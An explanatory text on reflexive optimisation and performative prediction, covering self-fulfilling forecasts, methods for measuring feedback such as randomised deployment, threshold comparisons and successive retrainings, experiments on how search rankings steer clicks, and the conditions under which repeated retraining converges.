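# Reflexive optimisation: optimising a system that changes in response

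## What it means for optimisation to change its own problem

Optimisation is the search for the best available option according to some measure. A delivery firm looks for the shortest route, a bank for the lending rule with the fewest defaults, and a news site for the ranking of articles that draws the most clicks. The usual mathematics treats the problem as fixed while the search goes on. This is nearly true for the delivery firm, since driving a route does not change its length. The assumption is less safe for the bank and the news site, because borrowers who learn what the lending rule rewards will apply differently, and the site's ranking affects which articles readers click on. Optimisation is reflexive when its own actions change the system it models, the objective it serves, or both.

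*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation as choosing from a set M an option x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every option m in M. M is the model, and f is the objective, the rule that ranks the options. The model represents a real system, called the phenomenon. In the bank's case, the phenomenon is a population of people who borrow and then repay or fail to. The model is a formula that turns an application form into a probability of repayment, and the objective might be profit per loan. The search uses only M and f, but it produces a policy (here a lending rule), and deployment, the step of putting that policy to use, happens among the borrowers.

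Carissimo and Korecki list several ways in which optimisation can fall short. The model may describe the phenomenon badly, or the user may pick a poor objective. Their "process limit" is a different matter: the act of optimising can itself alter M, or f, or both. Abstract problems are immune, because a mathematician hunting for the lowest point of a curve never moves the curve. (M does not rewrite itself either, of course. The phenomenon shifts, and the M on file stops describing it.)

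Their simplest example is finding the heaviest fish in an aquarium where all the fish have similar weights. Each fish has to be taken out of the water and weighed. Afterwards, some swim about in agitation, some defecate, and some eat from stress, which changes their weight. Suppose one fish weighs 1,000 grams and another 995, and the first loses 10 grams after being weighed. The search returns the first fish because it had the highest reading, but by the time the search ends it weighs 990 grams and the second fish is heavier.

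The second example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, treated as a procedure for finding the best students. Students know about the test in advance, so they practise the format, or cheat. Carissimo and Korecki point out that this goes further than the aquarium, where the fish only do what fish did before, because the exam creates things to do that did not exist without it. They add that richer families can buy tutoring, so the score comes to reflect wealth as well as skill, and they describe this as a change in f. That seems slightly off, because the rule still ranks the highest score first and the change is in what a high score is evidence of.

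The familiar story of the Hawthorne factory near Chicago needs correcting. In that story, experimenters in the 1920s varied the lighting and output rose at every change, brighter or dimmer, because the workers knew they were being watched. The economists Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the original records, which most experts believed had been destroyed, and found the supposed patterns "entirely fictional". According to their working paper (Levitt and List, 2009), the engineers changed the lights on Mondays. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lights stayed the same, because Saturday output was always low. In the second year of experiments, output also climbed in two rooms that had dropped out of the study.

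A small effect may remain. Output was 3 to 4 percent higher during experiments, but that difference disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between individual months. Workers also responded slightly more to artificial light than to daylight, by less than one percent of output for a typical change. The case that gave the effect its name is therefore poor evidence that people behave differently under observation, though they may well do so.

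### Three routes of feedback

Feedback can reach an optimisation problem by three routes, and the SAT will do to illustrate each of them.

The system being optimised can change in response. For example, an exam can lead pupils to spend the spring on practice papers instead of reading, so the exam ranks a population that it has partly shaped.

Optimising a measure can change what it measures. For example, a score that used to reflect skill can come to reflect both skill and tutoring, even if nobody's underlying ability has changed.

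Optimisation can change the people whose preferences define its goal. After living for twenty years with an exam that rewards quick answers to short questions, parents and admissions officers might come to think that being a good student means answering such questions quickly. They would then judge the exam a success by a standard they had learned from it.

In *Reflexive Measurement*, the philosopher Michelson (2022) uses two cases to distinguish changing a system from changing the measurement of it. In the first, a sociologist who wants to know what people around the world think of New York flies them there for an interview. The trip may well change the opinions the sociologist is trying to study. In the second, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which deports people, telephones households, announces who is calling, and asks whether the person on the line is an undocumented immigrant.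 The call doesn't change the number of undocumented immigrants, but it makes the answers unreliable. A lawyer who asked the same population the same question after offering free help with naturalisation would collect quite different data.

The remedies differ. If the system has changed, new data will at least describe the new system. If the measure has changed its meaning, more data from the same instrument will repeat the error, and Michelson argues that subtracting a constant bias will not correct it without some account of how the instrument affects the responses. The preference route is the most difficult because, as Carissimo and Korecki note, optimising for the old values may cause harm as judged by the new ones, and neither M nor f determines which values should count. Real cases usually involve more than one route, as the SAT clearly does.

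### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Social scientists first met the problem in forecasting. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the tools of economic theory and statistics could not by themselves make economic forecasting possible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), his reason was that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can anticipate that, and Holmes can anticipate Moriarty's response, so the reasoning never ends.

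Twenty years later, the sociologist Merton (1948) described and named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Merton called the result a "reign of error", since whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof. A self-fulfilling prediction moves the outcome towards what was predicted, while a self-defeating one moves it away, as when a forecast of light traffic draws enough drivers to fill the road. Merton called the second type the suicidal prophecy and discussed it only in a footnote.

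A self-fulfilling prediction is hard to tell from one that was simply right, because both are confirmed. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a counterfactual test, which is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the expectation was self-fulfilling only if low expectations would have led to poor results. This test may rule out even Merton's main example. He argued that white Americans believed Black Americans to be less able, spent less on their schooling, and then cited the results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, correcting it would not have changed the spending, and the case, though unjust, is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

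In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, the philosopher Harel (2026) prefers a comparison over time because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. On this definition, a theory is self-defeating if its predictions came true before the relevant people believed them and failed afterwards, and if the people's reaction was enough to cause the failure. A scientist can check the timing, but the Hawthorne lighting experiments show how such a check can mislead. Average output was higher on the Mondays when the engineers changed the lights than on the Saturdays before, but it rose by the same amount on Mondays when they left the lights alone. A before-and-after record can show that predictions stopped coming true, but showing that people's reaction was enough to cause the failure still requires some comparison with people who did not react or had nothing to react to.

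Merton thought that predictions could change what they predict only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not change its orbit. Harel gives the snow leopard as a counterexample. Zoologists warned decades ago that it might soon die out, governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and in 2017 the species came off the endangered list. The prediction came from a natural science and concerned an animal, but it could still affect the outcome because people were able to act on it.

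Almost every prediction has some effect on the world, so a further distinction is needed. The philosopher Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, distinguishes generic performativity, where communicating a claim has any effect at all, from reflexive performativity, where the effect falls on the thing the claim describes and bears on whether the claim is true. (The extreme case is constitutive performativity, as when someone makes "I resign" true by saying it.) If a doctor tells a patient that exercise lengthens life and the patient takes up running, the effect is large but only generic, because the link between exercise and lifespan hasn't changed. An economist who announces that a bank is unstable may make it unstable, which would be a reflexive effect.

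On Ortmann's account, whether using a claim affects its accuracy depends on what one takes the claim to be about. His example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which traders took up in the 1970s. As a description of market prices, the formula arguably became more accurate as traders adopted it, but their use of it had no effect on its accuracy as a statement of which price would be rational under given assumptions. The same distinction applies to optimisation. A route planner that sends thousands of lorries down a lane changes the traffic, and therefore the travel times it has to predict, but it doesn't change the height of the bridges, so its clearance data are unaffected.

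### When a public forecast can still come true

In Morgenstern's regress, a forecaster corrects a forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected figure, and so on. *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani to the philosopher Roger Buck, traces the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible to this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani had answered the regress about a decade earlier in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon published a parallel argument about election forecasts that same year.

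When a forecast p is published, people react to it, and the outcome is R(p), where p and R(p) both lie between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which means the gap R(p) − p is zero. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no outcome is below 0. At p = 1 it cannot be positive, because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous (has no jumps), the gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For many variables at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

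Take a road, and let the outcome be the fraction of its capacity that drivers fill. Suppose

outcome = 0.8 − 0.6 × forecast.

A forecast of 0.2 attracts drivers, and the road fills to 0.68. A forecast of 0.8 deters them, and it fills to 0.32. Both forecasts are self-defeating. To find a forecast that matches its outcome, we set p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives 1.6p = 0.8, so p = 0.5. Drivers still react to this forecast, but their reaction fills the road to exactly 0.5.

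The theorem requires less than one might expect. Harel sets out the assumptions: the outcome has finite bounds, the reaction is continuous, and a definite reaction function exists. Some of the reported failures of continuity look minor. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of ten percent, so an exact match between forecast and result may not exist. But if the voters' underlying tendency is smooth, publishing the crossing point will still give a forecast within half a vote of the result. A real jump in the reaction causes larger errors. Suppose drivers fill the road to 0.9 of capacity whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and to 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is then correct, and even the best misses by about 0.4.

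The other assumptions can fail as well. People may respond with an invention nobody could have foreseen, and then there is no R to write down. They may also set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that no forecast can be correct if they do, but thought the problem had little practical importance. Harel is less sure, and suggests that firms under price controls may deliberately create shortages to discredit the official who set the price, but admits that such cases would be hard to verify.

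Researchers disagree about how often the theorem applies. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had shown that when outcomes are uncertain and the forecast must be statistically correct, such a forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it is restricted to a very narrow class of data.

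Even where the theorem holds, it shows that the forecast exists but not how to find it. Anyone who knows R can solve for it, but real forecasters seldom know R. On this road, a forecaster can instead approach it by repeatedly publishing a figure, observing the result and publishing that result next, because each error is 0.6 times the size of the last. If drivers had reacted more than one for one, the errors would have grown.

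There may also be several correct forecasts. For example, if a newspaper predicts that customers will withdraw a fraction p of a bank's deposits, and they respond by withdrawing a fraction 3p² − 2p³, then predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true. A prediction of 0.4 leads to withdrawals of about 0.35, and one of 0.6 to about 0.65. If the newspaper keeps updating its prediction to match the latest withdrawals, predictions that start below 0.5 approach 0 and the bank recovers, while those that start above 0.5 approach 1 and the bank fails. The predictions become accurate in both cases.

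So a correct forecast need not bring about a good outcome, and a wrong one can. A road authority that wanted the road as empty as possible would publish a forecast of 1, meaning a full road. The road would then be only one-fifth full, and the forecast wrong by 0.8, at least until drivers stopped believing the authority. Steering means lowering a loss by changing the system rather than by describing it better.

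### From a single forecast to a policy

The 1954 argument concerns one public number, whereas a lending rule or a recommendation system makes a separate prediction for each person and gets back data on whole populations. Machine learning had no standard way to express the feedback from predictions to outcomes until 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction. The term refers both to prediction that influences the outcome it predicts and to the theory of learning under that condition.

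The central concept in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field is the distribution map, a function that takes any policy one could deploy and returns the data that deploying it would produce. For the bank, it pairs every possible lending rule with the applicants and repayments that would follow. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the map is constant, so that every policy produces the same data.

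Feedback strength is the steepness of the map from policy to data, or how much the data move per unit change in the policy. On the road it is 0.6, because raising the forecast by 0.1 lowers the outcome by 0.06. The formal version is a bound called sensitivity. A map has sensitivity ε if, for any two policies, the distance between the data they produce is at most ε times the distance between the policies. (The distance between two data sets is roughly the smallest average shift in the cases that would turn one set into the other.) At ε = 0 the problem is the ordinary, static one. Sensitivity ignores the sign of the slope, so a self-fulfilling road with a slope of +0.6 would have the same sensitivity as the self-defeating one.

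The newer theory also doesn't assume that perfect prediction is possible. In the road example, a forecast could match its outcome exactly, so the forecast that confirmed itself was also the most accurate one available. A formula for predicting repayment will always get some borrowers wrong, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a stable point and a performative optimum can then differ. A stable point is a policy that is best for the data it produces, so refitting to those data returns the same policy. A performative optimum is the policy with the lowest loss when each policy is judged on the data it would itself produce. The data at hand are enough to check for stability, but checking for the optimum requires knowing what would have happened under policies that nobody deployed.

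In the framework, only deployment changes the data. This simplification matters when anyone tries to measure the map, because a real bank's applicants also change with interest rates and the time of year, much as output at Hawthorne changed with the day of the week.

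## Finding out whether, and how strongly, a system reacts

If repayments fall after a lender introduces a new rule, the cause may be the rule or a recession that began soon afterwards. Before choosing a method for a reflexive problem, it helps to check that the problem is reflexive. Much of that work needs no statistics, and it begins with five questions.

1. Who sees the output, or feels its effects? The list should include people who act on it on someone else's behalf, such as loan officers and teachers. If nobody on the list would do anything differently, there is no feedback to look for.
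2. Which way does the reaction push? A video site's predictions tend to be self-fulfilling, because the site displays prominently whatever it expects a visitor to like. The road forecast was self-defeating.
3. How long does the reaction take? Drivers change route within minutes, but a school that flags a 14-year-old as a likely dropout must wait four years to see whether the pupil graduates.
4. How large is it, per unit change in the policy?
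5. Does it act on the inputs, the outcomes, or both?

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two reactions to a bank's model of default risk. The bank may charge customers with a high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default, so the prediction affects the outcome. Customers may also change their payment patterns to look safer, which changes the model's inputs. The bank could perhaps deal with the first reaction by predicting the risk of default at a stated interest rate. The second is harder to fix because it breaks the correlations that the model learned from earlier customers.

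Whether and how strongly a system reacts may also depend on its history. The basic theory assumes that people respond to each policy as if it were the first one deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this from settings in which the response depends on what came before. For example, if a navigation service has misled drivers twice, they may ignore its third forecast, even if it is good.

### Why past data mislead

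The direction and size of a reaction are hard to infer from past records. Suppose that the temperature of a room equals the outdoor temperature plus 2 degrees for every unit of fuel burned, and that a thermostat adjusts the heater to keep the room at 20 degrees. The heater burns 10 units when it is 0 degrees outside, 5 units at 10 degrees, and 3 units at 14 degrees. The records show no correlation between fuel and room temperature, even though burning fuel heats the room. They also show a perfect correlation between fuel and cold weather, from which an analyst might wrongly conclude that burning fuel lowers the outdoor temperature.

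Economists know this puzzle as Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and inflation since then to that of a room with a fairly good one. When money began to change hands faster, between 1988 and 1997, the Federal Reserve held the growth of the money supply to 3.2 percent a year. When money slowed down again, the Fed raised that growth to 7.5 percent. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady in both periods. Anyone who compared only money growth with inflation would conclude that more than doubling money growth had no effect on inflation, the opposite of what Friedman believed. He also thought that a change in money growth took about two years to have much effect on prices, so even the effects of the Fed's mistakes would show up in the records long afterwards.

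A policy that works well can even reverse the sign of a relationship. The economists McLeay and Tenreyro (2020) make this argument in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*. The Phillips curve, in the form they use, holds that inflation rises when the economy produces more than it can sustain. Let x be the gap between actual and sustainable output, let π be inflation measured from the bank's target, and suppose

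π = 0.5x + cost shock,

where a cost shock is something like a jump in the price of oil. A central bank that dislikes both inflation and unstable output might choose x to minimise π² + 0.25x². Raising x slightly changes this loss in proportion to 0.5π + 0.25x, which is zero when π = −0.5x. The bank therefore meets a cost shock of 1 with x = −1, and inflation is 0.5. It meets a shock of 2 with x = −2, and inflation is 1. An economist who plots these points finds a line that slopes down by 0.5, although the true curve slopes up by 0.5 and has held the whole time.

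The same problem arises when a policy responds to the conditions it is supposed to improve. For example, schools give extra help to the pupils they worry about most, so these pupils graduate less often than others, even if the help works.

### When the prediction is a fixed function of the inputs

With predictive models, it can also be hard to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the circumstances it was based on. A lender's risk score is usually a fixed function of the application form, so applicants with identical forms get identical scores. If people with high scores default more often, the cause could be the circumstances on the form or the high interest rate that the score brought them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that no amount of data collected under one such function can separate the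 two effects without further assumptions.

For example, suppose a lender's predicted loss on each customer (the score) is 0.4 times the customer's debt, and the actual loss turns out to be 0.5 times the debt. At least three explanations fit these figures perfectly, but they imply different results if the lender doubles its scores.

| Explanation of the loss | Loss when score = 0.4 × debt | Loss when score = 0.8 × debt |
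|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × debt, no feedback | 0.5 × debt | 0.5 × debt |
| 0.3 × debt + 0.5 × score | 0.5 × debt | 0.7 × debt |
| 0.1 × debt + 1.0 × score | 0.5 × debt | 0.9 × debt |

If the feedback strength is really 0.5, a model that learned "half the debt" from the old records will make predictions that are too low by 0.2 times the debt under the new scores. In general, the error from ignoring this kind of feedback is the feedback strength times the change in the prediction. A model can therefore fit the old records perfectly and still fail as soon as someone deploys a different model.

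A lender needs at least to record every prediction, because nobody can estimate the effect of a score that was never saved, a point Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress. But the table shows that records are not enough, and using them carelessly can do harm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated feedback on census income data and trained models with the recorded prediction as an extra input. When the prediction was a fixed function with no special structure, the extra input made forecasts under a new policy worse. It helped when the old predictions had a random component, came in discrete classes, or followed a more complicated formula than the direct effect of the inputs.

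The last of these conditions is the most tempting because it requires no change to the system. Suppose the score was 0.4 × debt + 0.1 × debt², and the losses were 0.5 × debt + 0.05 × debt². If debt's own effect on losses is linear, the squared term must have come through the score, and dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives a feedback strength of 0.5. But if debt also has a curved effect of its own, this calculation wrongly attributes that effect to the score, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for small updates near the current model, because the further a new model departs from the current one, the more the estimates' reliability depends on the assumptions.

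### Randomised deployment

The most dependable remedy is to vary the policy at random, independently of the conditions it normally responds to. In the heated room, that means burning one extra unit of fuel on days chosen by coin toss. The room will be 2 degrees warmer on those days on average, whatever the weather. Similarly, if the authority in the previous section tosses a coin each morning to choose between publishing a road forecast of 0.4 and one of 0.6, the road fills to an average of 0.56 after the lower forecast and 0.44 after the higher one. Dividing this difference of −0.12 by the 0.2 difference in forecasts gives a slope of −0.6.

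The authority randomises over days because drivers on the same morning share the same traffic. If it showed them different forecasts, a comparison between the groups would miss most of the effect. Randomising over individuals assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. When it does, the experimenter has to randomise over larger units, such as days, towns or schools, and will have fewer of them.

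A randomised experiment also covers only the range of policies tested. Adding a little noise to a credit score shows what small changes in the score do, but gives little evidence about the effect of doubling it. The lender may not be allowed to add noise at all, because that would amount to assigning interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say current lending regulation rules out.

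An experiment also has to run for longer than the system takes to react. In 2014 the US Department of Education began a trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students. It randomly assigned about half of the schools to adopt an early warning system, which predicts which students will drop out. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, while suspensions and low grades had not changed. The trial was too short to show whether the early warning system achieved its purpose of raising graduation rates.

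### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

When nobody can randomise, a cut-off in the policy may help to estimate an action's effect. If a school acts when a score falls below a line, students just above and just below the line should be nearly alike except for the action. A sudden difference in their outcomes is then the effect of the action. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that, without the action, the outcome would change smoothly with the score across the line.

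Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, applied it to the early warning system that Wisconsin had run since 2012. Each year the system estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label ought to make its own prediction less likely to come true, since its purpose is to bring help that keeps the student in school.

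The researchers first checked whether staff opened the scores, and login records for 2018 to 2021 showed that staff in about two-thirds of districts did so at least once a year. How the schools then responded is less clear. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed how to act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded which students got what help.

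Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk ones. The system ranked students well, but these rates don't show whether the labels helped or harmed them. The scores also consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but either successful help or a badly fitted model would produce that pattern.

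A fairer comparison is between students close to the threshold. The state added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled a student high-risk if the total fell below 0.785. Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose total was within 0.01 of that threshold, in districts that used the system.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
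| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but both intervals include zero. An effect of nearly 5 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study drew on about 215,000 students, but fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the high-risk line to count. It would have needed roughly twice as many near the line for the interval around the same estimate to exclude zero. The study also measures the label's effect only for students near the line, and a student with a score of 0.3 might respond quite differently.

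Later work has described the result more confidently. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite it as showing a discontinuous jump in graduation at the cut-off, which is more than the 2023 estimates can support. Their broader point does not depend on Wisconsin. When people act on thresholds, a tiny change in a score can switch an action on or off, and a single slope then describes the individual's response badly. (Across a large population the change may still look smooth, because a small adjustment to the model pushes only a few students over the line.)

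The threshold comparison measures the reaction to a label, not the value of the prediction behind it, so even a clear effect would not have shown that Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Perdomo and colleagues trained a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11 percent of students it ranked as most at risk, 68 percent graduated on time, compared with 61 percent in the group chosen by a model that also used individual records. If help raises the chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points for every student in either group, using either model would raise the graduation rate equally. The simpler model does, however, miss struggling students in good schools.

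### Estimating feedback from two successive retrainings

Many organisations retrain their models routinely, and each retraining is a small experiment in changing the policy. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two of them can be enough to recover the feedback strength. He assumes that the average outcome for a case with features x is

s(x) + β f(x),

where f(x) is the deployed prediction, β is the feedback strength, and s(x) is a part that the model does not influence. For a video site, the outcome might be the time a visitor spends on a video, and s(x) would reflect the video's quality.

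A model fitted by least squares predicts the average outcome, so each new model equals s plus β times the old one. Subtracting one round from the next removes s:

f₃ − f₂ = β (f₂ − f₁).

The second change in the forecast is β times the first. In the road example, a forecast of 0.2 produces an outcome of 0.68, and publishing 0.68 as the next forecast produces 0.392. The changes are +0.48 and −0.288, and their ratio is −0.6, the correct value of β. The forecaster can then calculate s = 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.8 and solve for the correct forecast of 0.5 as before, without waiting for the sequence to settle.

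With many cases, the estimate combines the changes in all of their predictions:

b = average of (f₃ − f₂)(f₂ − f₁) / average of (f₂ − f₁)².

If retraining first raises the predicted viewing times of two videos by 10 and 20 seconds, and then by 5 and 10, b is (50 + 200) / (100 + 400) = 0.5. In ordinary least squares, b equals β. If the fitting procedure also penalises large predictions, with a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, then β = (1 + δ)b. (Hardt uses such penalties mainly to make retraining converge when feedback is strong.)

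The method takes little effort and needs no randomisation, but it assumes that s and β stay the same over both rounds. If the road's baseline rises from 0.8 to 0.9 before the second outcome because a nearby bridge has closed, the second outcome is 0.492 instead of 0.392, and the estimate is −0.39. The error is worse in a system with a steady trend and no feedback. If viewing times rise by 10 seconds a month for reasons unrelated to the model, each new model will predict 10 seconds more than the last, the ratio will be 1, and the site will appear to have very strong feedback. Hardt derives the general result that when the environment drifts, the second change contains extra terms for the movement in s and β, so the ratio no longer isolates the feedback.

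The formula divides by the size of the first change, so sampling noise can dominate the estimate once retraining has nearly settled. It also measures only the effect on outcomes for given inputs. This makes the estimate robust to changes in how often each kind of case appears, but a lender whose rule drives away half its applicants could still find a β of zero.

### Performative power and online search

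Feedback strength is a rate, and a regulator may care more about the total effect a firm could have. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this. Take the firm's current action a₀ and a set A of alternatives. For each alternative a, find the average over participants of the expected change in some outcome z:

average of E|z(a₀) − z(a)|.

Performative power is the largest value this reaches for any a in A. If the road authority currently publishes 0.5 and could publish anything from 0.3 to 0.7, its power over how full the road gets is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The number depends on the outcome and the alternatives the investigator chooses, so it means little without them.

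Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how strongly traffic responds to changes in online search results, with a European antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its search results and displaying its own service in prominent boxes. A central question in the case was how much traffic such changes could move.

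The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they changed what users saw. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted each page of results and randomly left it alone or altered it, for example by swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. Repeating a search produced the same arrangement. The team also discarded each participant's first four days of clicks, in case people behaved differently while the experiment was fresh in their minds. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected nearly 57,000 clicks from 85 people, and about 45,600 of those clicks were usable.

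Google's first result normally drew 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it drew 24 percent, a drop of more than two-fifths. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, well over half. On pages where a shopping box would normally appear, a one-place demotion combined with ads and boxes above it cut the first result's clicks by 66 percent, though such pages made up only 3.2 percent of the data. Google could do more than make these rearrangements, so the results set a lower limit on its power over these users.

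Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a site that judged its rankings by clicks would have found support for every order in the experiment. Google's usual order does seem to reflect relevance to some extent, since its usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when moved there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect this to the antitrust case with a hypothetical shopping site. The site gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while it ranks first or second. If a layout change removes about 53 percent of the site's clicks in those positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30 percent, of the site's traffic. The 80 percent is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70 percent is an assumption, and the 53 percent is scaled down from the estimate for the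 small set of shopping pages.

The participants were people whom the researchers knew or contacted by email, so they may not represent search users in general. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain. Bing accounted for only about 600 searches, too few for a firm estimate. The design also relies on the assumption that altering one page does not affect how a person uses the next. This is reasonable for small random changes. The researchers deliberately kept the changes small because an experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week when the quality of results suffered. But the assumption leaves out slow reactions. If Google demoted good results permanently, some users might learn to scroll further or switch to another search engine, and the demoted sites might redesign their pages or buy advertisements.

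## Retraining on the data a model has changed

An organisation whose model has become inaccurate usually collects fresh data and refits the model. If the old model changed the data, the new one will change them too, and the organisation may soon have to refit again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper founded the theory of performative prediction, worked out the conditions under which this process ends.

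Let θ stand for a model's parameters (the numbers that define it) and D(θ) for the data that appear while θ is in use. Retraining starts from some model θ₀ and repeats one step:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

If G denotes this step, then θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), and a stable point is a model for which G(θ) = θ.

The simplest example has one number to predict. Suppose a prediction p leads to

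outcome = 10 + b × p,

and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for any batch of data is its average outcome. For b = 0.5, p could be the number of minutes a video site expects visitors to spend on a video. The site first predicts 0, and visitors spend 10 minutes. It then predicts 10, displays the video more prominently, and they spend 15. The predictions run 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

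For b = −1.5, p could be a forecast of how many minutes slower than usual a long motorway journey will be. A forecast of 0 leads to a delay of 10 minutes. A forecast of 10 keeps so many drivers away that the journey is 5 minutes faster than usual. Retraining then gives a forecast of −5, which attracts so many drivers that the delay is 17.5 minutes. A forecast of 4 is stable because it leads to a delay of 4 minutes, but retraining moves away from it. The successive forecasts of 0, 10, −5 and 17.5 differ from it by 4, 6, 9 and 13.5 minutes, a gap that grows by half each time.

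### Why retraining settles when feedback is weak

In this example, retraining settles whenever b is between −1 and 1. The theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extends this condition to models with many parameters and to data whose inputs and outcomes may both shift. It uses three constants.

- Sensitivity, ε, is the bound on feedback strength: the data move by at most ε per unit change in the model.
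- Smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. (The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameters change.) When the model or a data point moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum amount of curvature. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most ρ = εβ/γ. For the squared error in the example, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1.

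The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, that lie a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr. Swapping one data set for the other therefore changes the slope of the average loss, at any given model, by at most βεr. Now consider G(θ′), the best model for the second data set. It sits at the bottom of its own bowl, where the slope is zero, so on the first data set its slope is at most βεr. The first bowl has a curvature of at least γ, which means that a model with so small a slope must lie within βεr/γ of the bottom. The bottom of the first bowl is G(θ). Hence

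distance from G(θ) to G(θ′) ≤ ρ × distance from θ to θ′.

(If the parameters have limits, the best model may sit at a limit where the slope isn't zero, but the same inequality holds.)

When ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Such a step is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Successive changes shrink geometrically, so repeated retraining converges to a fixed point. There cannot be a second one, because retraining would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both unchanged.

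Convergence takes longer the closer ρ is to 1. With b = 0.5, eight rounds bring the prediction within 0.1 of the stable point. With b = 0.95, the stable point is 200 and reaching the same accuracy takes 149 rounds, which is more than 12 years for a firm that retrains once a month.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 argument about public forecasts. The theorem adds a method for finding the stable point, but also a requirement that the feedback be weak.

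Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The need for curvature is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose a trader can hold any position from −1 (selling short) to 1 (buying), and the trader's loss is the position times the amount by which the share is overpriced. The trader's own position raises the price by 0.01 per unit. After buying 1, the trader finds the share overpriced by 0.01, and the best position at that price is −1. The share is then underpriced by 0.01, and the best position is 1 again. Holding nothing would be stable, but retraining swings between −1 and 1 for ever, even though the feedback strength is only 0.01. Because the loss is a straight line, even a tiny change in price can reverse its slope and move its lowest point from one end to the other.

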